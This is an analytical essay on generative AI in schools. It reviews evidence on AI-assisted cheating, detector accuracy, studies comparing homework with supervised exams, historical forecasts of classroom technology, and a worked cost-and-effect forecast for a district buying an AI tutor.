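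Misconduct records don't rely on students' honesty, but they are shaped by what universities look for. British universities proved nearly 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, three times as many as a year earlier, according to the recruitment site Academic Jobs. In the same academic year, 3 percent of British undergraduates told pollsters that they had put AI text directly into assessed work. With about two million undergraduates, that would be 60,000 people, or nearly nine for every proven case. Because universities catch so few, a threefold rise could reflect more cheating, more suspicious lecturers, or a new category for recording AI cases. The number could also fall while students cheat as much as ever, if universities stop pursuing cases that are hard to prove.

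Many of those cases start with a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Topaz and Bahl review tests of these programs. In a 2023 test, fourteen detectors missed about a fifth of AI passages, and about half of those that had been edited or paraphrased. In another test, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. A 2026 comparison of four newer detectors found few false alarms, though the researchers still advised against using detectors as the only evidence.

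Suppose a college checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The detector catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 900, so it flags 80 + 18 = 98 essays. The next year students cheat just as much but edit the AI's text before submitting it, and the detector catches only half of the AI essays. It now flags 50 + 18 = 68. The apparent rate of cheating has dropped from 9.8 to 6.8 percent, and more than a quarter of the flagged essays were not written by AI.

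All these figures also go out of date quickly. A writer in Times Higher Education (2026) points out that students in 2024 studies used much weaker AI than students use now.

### The Turkish high school experiment

In the best-known test of what students lose by getting answers from AI, the students had permission to use it, so they weren't cheating. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study included about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 and had four 90-minute sessions, on topics that made up about 15 percent of the mathematics course. In each session, students practiced problems with the help their group had been given, then took an exam without any help.

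One group practiced with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but included teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers. A control group used the textbook. Students with GPT Base solved 48 percent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 percent lower on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems and did no better or worse on the exam, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The 17 percent is relative, so a class that would have averaged 60 points would average about 50.

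Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a crutch. Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned nothing extra, which is just as useful for a teacher to know. Homework marks stop being a guide to learning once students have AI help, even of the approved kind. GPT Tutor's hints did prevent most of the harm, but students in the classroom experiment couldn't open a different chatbot. At home, a student whose tutor withholds the answer can get it elsewhere in seconds.

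It is uncertain how much of the 17 percent would carry over to ordinary homework. The control group practiced properly, in class, with a teacher present. At home, some students would have copied a friend's answers or done nothing, so they have less practice to lose. But the exam came minutes after the practice, and a student who skips practice for a whole year might fall further behind with each new topic.

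*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found a milder form of the same split between homework and exams. Half the students in a course on mathematical proof got early access to an AI tutor. They scored 0.23 SD higher on homework than the students who didn't have it yet, but the advantage disappeared once everyone had the tutor. Neither group gained on exams.

### Homework against supervised exams

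A school can measure AI's effect on learning without relying on student confessions or AI detectors. It can compare marks on unsupervised homework with scores on supervised exams, tracking both from before November 2022. If homework marks rise while exam scores hold steady, students are getting more help but learning about as much as before. If exam scores also fall, the help is probably reducing how much they learn. Earlier research provides a baseline, since people did better without supervision long before chatbots. Across 49 studies that Topaz and Bahl cite, unsupervised test-takers scored 0.20 SD higher on average than supervised ones.

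Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, compared take-home and supervised exam scores in one class in spring 2026. His 86 students averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm, and about 40 had perfect scores. He then announced a supervised final, and 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. The average for the 59 who took it fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final, and Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had cheated with AI.

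Critics answered that the final may have been harder or the students more anxious. Topaz and Bahl tested these explanations on the published scores. A harder exam or general nerves would lower most students' scores by similar amounts, so the students who did best on the midterm should still have done best on the final. Topaz and Bahl calculated that the correlation between the two scores should have been about 0.4 to 0.7 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), and studies from before ChatGPT found about 0.6. In Serrano's class it was 0.06, so midterm scores barely predicted final scores. Students may have submitted answers that weren't their own, but the final may also have tested different skills, and the scores can't identify individual cheaters.

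*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of homework marks, homework times and monthly closed-book exam results for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 across a whole county in central China. The students reported when they had started using AI, and the paper used difference-in-differences to compare those who started with those who never did. After six months, AI users' homework scores were 18 percent higher, their time spent on an assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, and their exam scores were 20 percent lower.

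The loss was concentrated among the 81 percent of AI users who finished homework faster than the quickest non-users and still got high marks. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did nearly as well on exams. The harm came from the practice that students skipped, which is the displacement term in the sum.

Strömberg and colleagues estimate the exam loss at 1.4 SD. Averaging seven to nine subjects makes students' scores less spread out, and they note that the loss is about half as large, 0.7 SD, when measured against the spread of scores in a single subject, as is more usual. Even 0.7 SD is very large, about four times the loss in the West Point laptop trial and enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 24th. Even in a strong school system, a student who learned nothing for six months would fall behind by only 0.10 to 0.15 SD on a general test. Skipping practice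 could hurt much more on monthly exams, which cover what the class has just studied, but that doesn't explain the equally large estimated losses on the entrance exams, which cover years of material.

Part of the loss may therefore have another cause. Gabriel Demombynes, writing in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, suggests that some students may have turned to AI when their parents left to work in another region, which lowers children's scores by itself. He expects this to explain little, since students without AI almost never fell as far. The entrance-exam estimates are also limited because they describe students at least two years after they started using AI. By June 2025, that covered only those who had started by mid-2023, when few students in the county used AI, and these early users may have been unusual in other ways. The study is good evidence that outsourcing homework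 lowers exam scores, but poor evidence of how much.

Rismanchian and colleagues got a smaller number using a different comparison. They studied ten years of records from ALEKS, a math program used by more than four million students a year. Students could paste its word problems into a chatbot, but had to solve its graph problems by moving points on the screen. Before ChatGPT, the time students spent on the two kinds of problem followed similar trends. Over the eleven quarters after its release, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31 percent in high school, 27 percent in college and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. On college placement tests, the time gap appeared only when no one was supervising.

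They then looked at supervised placement tests, where the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. That would lower the share of students solving a problem from 60 percent to about 53 percent. By a standard conversion, this is a loss of about 0.16 SD, with a range from almost nothing to about 0.32. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent.

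Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains why scores fell when students were supervised and rose when they weren't. The rise is hard to explain otherwise. The fall has at least one other possible explanation, which is that American students' reading has been getting worse and word problems require more reading than graphs do. The two kinds of problem followed parallel trends in the two years before ChatGPT, which is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out. The placement tests and the study-time records also come from different groups of students, so no one can link a particular student's skipped problem to a wrong answer. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

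Rismanchian told FutureEd that the same thing might be happening in writing and science. Those subjects have no obvious equivalent of the graph problem, and even in mathematics it may soon stop working as a comparison, because newer AI can read images and operate a browser. Researchers who want to repeat the study in a few years will have to rely more on supervised exams, ideally with some of the same questions students answered before 2022.

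## The argument from laptops and phones to AI

Researchers have had only about four years to study chatbots in schools, so many people who forecast their effects turn to the longer record of film, radio, online courses, laptops and phones. The conclusion they most often draw is that AI will change little. The argument goes like this:

1. Forecasts for earlier classroom technologies were too high.
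2. AI in class belongs to the same reference class, meaning the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one.
3. Whatever made the earlier forecasts wrong is still true of schools.
4. So the average effect of AI on learning will be small.

The argument from laptops and phones to AI is a useful check on sales claims, because a company can always explain why its product should work but will find it harder to dismiss the results of similar products. However, each step of the argument needs its own evidence, and the conclusion is only about the average effect, which can be close to zero while some students gain and others lose.

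### Justin Reich's version

Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, is probably the best-known defender of this view. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast interview *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All (with Justin Reich)* (2026), he describes three patterns from a century of classroom technology. First, teachers start by using a new tool to do what they already did, so the same notes moved from chalkboards to whiteboards to projectors. Second, the benefits go mainly to people who are already well off. He says the free online college courses that became popular in 2012 mostly helped people earn a second master's degree. Third, software improves learning only where teachers have time to experiment, principals change the rules and families learn new ways to help.

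Reich expects modest gains from AI because almost everything that works in education brings modest gains. A school that works hard might get one percent better in a year, then try for another percent. He thinks good uses of AI will take 10 or 20 years to develop.

In MIT News' *On technology in schools, think evolution, not revolution*, Reich said that students mostly use AI in schools to do their homework, which is "probably not good for learning, on net". In *History warns us to beware of AI hype for schools*, he writes that by 2035 AI may look like the web, which schools kept despite the risks because it was so useful, or like phones, which many schools now restrict.

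In the same essay he says he has never found a country, state or city that rapidly adopted a new digital technology and saw lasting benefits for its students. He knows the field well, but his observation is stronger evidence against large benefits than small ones. If the first countries to connect their classrooms to the internet had gained 0.05 SD from it, that gain couldn't be distinguished from the effects of other differences between countries. Peru's school internet program is a partial exception. Mathematics scores there rose over several years, but Peru connected its schools gradually.

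Reich gives no effect size, and neither do most of the optimists he criticizes. Average gains of 0.05 SD and 0.15 SD could both be called "modest", though 0.15 SD would be among the better results for any school program.

### Were the earlier forecasts really too high?

The usual evidence is a list of famous failures. According to MIT News, Thomas Edison said in 1913 that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that film would change the school system completely within ten years. In 1922, a year before that deadline, he was still predicting that film would soon replace textbooks. Reich notes that Edison supported this prediction with invented statistics of 2 percent efficiency for text and 100 percent for film.

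A list of failed forecasts leaves out cautious forecasters like Mark Warschauer, so it can't show how often forecasts fail. Retelling can also make a bad forecast sound worse. Reich recalls Sebastian Thrun, co-founder of the online-course company Udacity, predicting that only 50 universities would be left in ten years. Wired reported in 2012 that Thrun expected ten institutions to be left in 50 years. That also looks unlikely, but the 50 years don't end until 2062.

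A fairer test is to collect forecasts before a study has results and count all of them. Researchers can do this on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where they describe a planned study and invite people to predict the outcome. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated the effects on average. This supports the first step of the argument, using a sample that was not selected for failed predictions. But the average forecast was also a good guide to the actual effect, so forecasts that are too high can still be useful if they are scaled down. Forecasters with expertise in a study's field were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

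Averaging forecasts makes them much more accurate. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts to predict how 15 different payments and psychological nudges would affect people's effort on a simple task. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual ones. A school board that relies on one confident speaker, whether for or against AI, loses this gain in accuracy.

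Officials who choose programs may be more optimistic about their effects than researchers are. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, many of them at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants predicted how much cash payments to families, or school meals, would raise enrollment in a hypothetical place where 90 percent of children were enrolled in school. Policymakers predicted larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in their predictions, although they knew less about the programs.

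The policymakers' optimism wasn't clearly a mistake. Vivalt and Coville compared the predictions with 36 estimates from studies of cash payments. The estimates between 0 and 10 percentage points averaged 4.4. The policymakers' predictions were distributed much like these estimates, so unless the studies overestimated the effects, the researchers were too pessimistic.

When they saw new results, both groups reacted more strongly to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to the margin of error. Their ranges for the true effect would be 31 percent narrower than the evidence justified. A superintendent with these habits would take the 0.26 SD gain from the Gemini trial in Sierra Leone almost at face value, despite its wide margin of error. The participants did better when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, and anyone who briefs a school board could easily make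 the same change.

Researchers have collected few forecasts about AI in education. At the end of their experiment with undergraduates, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Students who were allowed to use AI gave estimates close to the measured effect. Students who were not allowed to use it estimated a gain of about 25 points, while the measured gain was 7.2 points on the first test and 3.9 a week later. Like the second group, a district deciding whether to buy an AI tutor has to predict its effect without having used it.

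AI models can also make such forecasts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of recent studies, including one on school phone bans, and compared their predictions with results that were released after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had a median error of 0.053 SD over 862 predictions, compared with 0.082 SD for guessing the average result of the other papers. That is a strong result across such varied subjects, and part of the remaining error is random noise in the studies. But 0.053 SD is nearly two-thirds of the second-year gain in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, so an error that size could make a tutor that barely works look like a good one.

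### Laptops, practice software or human tutors

The claim that AI belongs with earlier technologies is the weakest step in the argument. Those technologies had very different results from one another, so a forecast depends mostly on which of them the forecaster compares AI to.

| Past cases | Typical average effect | Similar to an AI tutor | Different from an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| School laptops | about zero in most large studies | a general-purpose machine that can distract | does no teaching itself |
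| Mathematics practice software | 0.05 to 0.20 SD in trials | marks each answer at once | shows hints that someone wrote in advance |
| Human tutoring | about 0.3 SD | responds to the student's own mistake | a person who notices when the student stops trying |

The range for practice software comes from Oreopoulos and Low, who summarize two decades of field experiments. In *Unfulfilled Promise*, a history of 40 years of school technology, Tom Vander Ark likewise writes that technology largely failed to improve results, apart from some gains from mathematics programs such as ASSISTments, Cognitive Tutor and DreamBox. One likely reason is that practice software determines what a student does by setting a problem, marking the answer and choosing the next problem, whereas a laptop leaves all of this to the teacher and the student.

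The results for AI tutors so far are closest to those for practice software. The gain in Tennessee was 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, near the bottom of the range, and most of the comparison schools were already using some practice software. Both technologies also seem to do best in the same conditions. Oreopoulos and Low note that practice software has produced larger gains where it replaced especially weak lessons. The largest gains from AI tutors in ordinary schools have come from similar places. Students in eleven Ghanaian schools who used Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, for two sessions a week gained about 0.36 SD, and the Gemini classes in Sierra Leone also gained far more than students in Tennessee.

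The gains from practice software have shrunk when schools bought it widely. Vander Ark cites a pre-pandemic survey in which schools used only 16 percent of their software licenses as fully as intended, and another study in which 67 percent of software products went unused. If those 16 percent produced the full trial gain of 0.05 to 0.20 SD and the rest produced nothing, the average gain across all licenses would be 0.008 to 0.032 SD. So even a reference class that favors AI implies a small average effect when a district buys software and does nothing else.

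An ordinary chatbot used at home is harder to classify. Contractor and Reyes point out that generative AI combines features of general-purpose devices and practice software, and can also do students' work for them. Answer sites such as Chegg did some of that work, but no laptop could write a new essay on request. No past case matches chatbots well, so direct evidence, such as comparisons of homework marks with supervised exam scores, is a better guide than analogy.

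### What is different this time

Supporters of AI give several reasons why the old causes of failure no longer apply. One is that, at almost no extra cost per conversation, a language model can read a student's working, find the misunderstanding and answer a follow-up question, whereas older software showed a standard hint.

This removes a limitation of older software, but it helps only when students use the feature. Reich describes the same problem with older learning materials, where high-performing students pressed a button for extra help and the students who most needed it did not. In Tennessee, the median student wrote to Khanmigo in 14 percent of exercise sessions. If a better tutor doubled what students learned in those sessions and changed nothing in the rest, total learning would rise by about 14 percent, and a gain of 0.08 SD would become about 0.09 SD.

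Another difference is that AI models have improved quickly since most of the trials. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and some can speak, draw diagrams and follow what a student is doing on the screen. But accuracy doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle even in 2025. Eedi's tutors found few factual errors in the messages they checked, and their edits mostly changed the pace. Stronger models will be better at doing students' homework for them, but they will raise the average effect by much more if they also get better at keeping students working.

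Chatbots also spread differently. Reich calls AI an "arrival technology" because it reaches students whether or not their school has chosen it. Few purchases and low use limited the effect of One Laptop per Child, but students can use a chatbot for homework without their school buying it or training anyone. Low use is therefore no longer a reason to expect a small effect.

The missing obstacle could make the effect larger in either direction, and the evidence of harm is at least as strong as the evidence of benefit. The ALEKS study found that students did about 0.16 SD worse on the supervised problems they could most easily have given to a chatbot. Reich thinks it quite possible that teachers now assign millions of minutes less homework, which could greatly reduce the time students spend learning. When the interviewer suggested that this was transformative, he replied that it was not transformative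 in any good sense. Citing him for the view that AI will change little leaves out this possible large loss of practice.

The evidence on laptops and phones suggests that AI bought by schools will produce small average gains. It is much weaker evidence that AI will change little overall.

### The Christensen Institute's diagnosis

Michael Horn, a co-author of *Disrupting Class*, expects AI to disappoint in ordinary schools for another reason. In *Why edtech and AI will continue to disappoint in conventional classrooms* (Christensen Institute, 2025), he argues that schools have "crammed" technology into a system built around age groups. A tutor that lets a student move ahead by a year is of little use if the class has to finish the seventh-grade curriculum in June, whatever each student already knows. He quotes the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who make the same point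 about AI in *Power and Prediction*. They imagine schools where students stay with their age group socially but work with different teachers and tutors depending on what they need to learn.

Horn's main evidence is a pair of 2019 studies of Teach to One, a mathematics program designed to start each student at their own level. A federally funded evaluation found no effect, which Horn attributes to the schools being more concerned with covering grade-level material. The other study, funded by the Gates Foundation, found that students who stayed in the program gained 23 percent more than students nationally. In schools that held themselves accountable for growth instead of grade-level results, the gain was 53 percent above the national average.

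These studies are weaker evidence than Horn suggests. The favorable one compared students with a national average, not with similar students at similar schools. It also counted only students who stayed enrolled, and they probably differ from those who moved away. Schools that judged themselves by growth may have been better run in other ways. Horn's theory predicts a difference like the one between 23 and 53 percent, but motivated schools would produce the same pattern without any special match between the software and the timetable.

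Horn and Reich make similar predictions about AI in schools as they are now. Horn is "fairly confident the impact will be minimal", and Reich expects modest gains. They disagree about what would help. Reich favors many small experiments over a decade or more, while Horn wants new kinds of schools and is most hopeful about small private schools that parents can pay for with public money. Horn's earlier predictions about online courses in *Disrupting Class* are a reason to treat his forecasts with caution.

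Horn's theory could still produce a testable prediction. If the age-based timetable is what limits AI, the same AI tutor should produce clearly larger gains in schools that let students move at their own pace. A lottery for places at such schools could test this. Supporters would have to say in advance which schools qualify, or they could explain any disappointing result by saying that the school had not changed enough.

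### If AI changes what is worth teaching

These comparisons all leave out the possibility that AI may change what students need to learn. Laptops changed how students learned, but few people thought they made algebra or essay writing pointless. If AI does much of the work that schools prepare students for, today's tests may measure the wrong things, and a forecast of small gains on them would be correct but unimportant.

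Reich says that science can't yet choose between two accounts of what students will need. In one, using AI well is a difficult skill, so schools should teach it early and give students more and more tasks to do with AI. In the other, getting an answer out of AI is easy, but judging the answer is hard. A person who asks a chatbot about plumbing, for example, needs to know about plumbing to tell whether the answer is any good. If the second account is right, the subjects that schools already teach become more valuable. When Reich visited Google DeepMind, he asked the engineers whether they knew how to train a junior engineer to write code with an AI assistant, and none said yes.

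Earlier guesses about which new skills to teach have often been wrong. In 2003, Reich taught students to judge websites with a checklist of features such as citations, authorship and whether the address ended in .org or .com. The first peer-reviewed study of an effective method came out in 2019. It found that novices who used the checklist did very badly at telling true from false, while experts quickly left a page to see what other sources said about it. By then, schools had taught the ineffective checklist method to millions of students for nearly two decades. The advice to teach every child to code may also turn out to be wrong.

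The objection that test scores will no longer matter makes long-range forecasts of them less interesting, but it doesn't make higher scores more likely. Someone who predicts that AI will raise mathematics scores can't excuse a disappointing result by saying that those scores no longer matter. They would have to name a different outcome beforehand, such as how well students can find the errors in an AI's answer, and measure it against a comparison group.

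### A forecast for one district

If a district buys practice software with an AI tutor for all 10,000 of its middle-school students for the 2027–28 school year, how much higher will their average mathematics score be in spring 2028 than it would have been without the purchase?

The starting point is the Tennessee trial, in which each hour of practice raised scores by an estimated 0.0072 SD. The calculation then needs several assumptions:

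- Reserved time: the district keeps its existing remedial sessions, which include 20 percent of students, and uses the software there. This share is invented.
- Hours in those sessions: students practice for 10.8 hours a year, as in the second year in Tennessee.
- Hours for everyone else: 3 a year. This is a guess, based on the few hours a year that a typical American user of Khan Academy practices.
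- Displacement: the 0.0072 SD is already net of the remedial work that the software replaced. The other students lose ordinary lessons, which probably teach more. If a year of mathematics is worth 0.25 SD and takes 150 hours of lessons, an hour teaches about 0.0017 SD. Subtracting all of it leaves 0.0055 SD per hour. This is a harsh adjustment, because it assumes that the remedial work in Tennessee taught nothing.
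- Other chatbots: students use them for homework as much as they would have without the purchase.

The remedial students contribute 0.2 × 10.8 × 0.0072 = 0.016 SD to the average, and the others contribute 0.8 × 3 × 0.0055 = 0.013 SD. The forecast is a gain of about 0.03 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

Changing only the number of hours shows how much the forecast depends on use:

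| Case | Remedial students | Other students | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start | 5.7 hours, as in Tennessee's first year | 1 hour | 0.01 SD |
| Middle | 10.8 hours | 3 hours | 0.03 SD |
| Reserved time for everyone | 10.8 hours | 10.8 hours | 0.06 SD |

The gain per hour is also uncertain. The margin of error for the Tennessee estimate runs from about zero to 0.015 SD, and the top of that range would double the middle forecast to about 0.06 SD. A reasonable range for the district is therefore 0 to 0.06 SD, with 0.03 SD as the best guess. This range is a judgment, not a formal confidence interval, and it leaves out the less likely case in which the software does harm.

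Two comparisons with past programs suggest that the forecast is about right. The calculation from Vander Ark's license figures gave 0.008 to 0.032 SD for practice software schools buy widely. Kraft's median for trials of all kinds of education programs with more than 2,000 students was 0.03 SD. The estimated gain per hour for Khan Academy in classes without an AI tutor, 0.0047 SD, is also close to the 0.0055 SD used here for ordinary lessons.

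Improving the tutor would raise the forecast less than reserving practice time for every student would. If students wrote to a redesigned tutor in half of their sessions and learned twice as much in those sessions, the middle forecast would rise from 0.03 to a little over 0.04 SD. Making both changes would raise it to about 0.09 SD. Someone who forecasts a gain of 0.3 SD from an AI tutor in an ordinary American district therefore has to expect far more practice, far more learning per hour, or both.

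Other uncertainties are harder to put in numbers. Oreopoulos and Low measured gains on a test whose scores the software also uses to choose each student's exercises. They had also planned to report results from Tennessee's state test, but had not added them as of August 2026. If the gain on that test is smaller, the district should lower its forecast. The trial schools also had support from researchers that an ordinary district might not get. On the other hand, earlier studies of Khan Academy found that stronger students gain more from each hour, so students outside the remedial sessions may do better than the Tennessee figure suggests.

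A district shouldn't multiply the forecast by the number of years it plans to keep the software. In the program's second year, Tennessee students who were new to it gained 0.22 SD, while those who had also had it the year before gained 0.09 SD. The groups were small and may have differed in other ways, but the result doesn't support assuming that students will gain the same amount each year.

Even a gain of 0.03 SD could be worth the cost. Oreopoulos and Low put that cost at about $15 per student a year, so the district would pay $150,000 and gain about 0.2 SD per $100 spent per student. By the earlier calculation, human tutoring yields 0.015 SD per $100, though the gain per tutored child is much larger. The $15 covers only the license, because Tennessee's schools already had the laptops and staff. Reich warns that schools often pay for a platform and then for more people to manage it, and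 Vander Ark puts total spending on school technology at about $750 per student a year.

The district would find it hard to check its forecast. If it gave the software to 5,000 students by lottery and withheld it from the other 5,000, the standard error of the difference would be √(2/5,000) = 0.02 SD, so a true gain of 0.03 SD could easily be statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adjusting for earlier scores would roughly halve the error if they explained 70 percent of the variation in later scores.

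The district could check its assumptions about use much sooner. By October it would know how many hours students were practicing and how often they wrote to the tutor, and could revise the forecast or reserve more time. Early records may also contain information about learning. Stanford (2025) describes a study in which two to five hours of data from a tutoring program or learning game helped predict students' scores on outside tests several months later. Those predictions identify students who are likely to score well, but they don't measure how much the software helps, since a student who was already good at mathematics will do well both in the software and on the tests.
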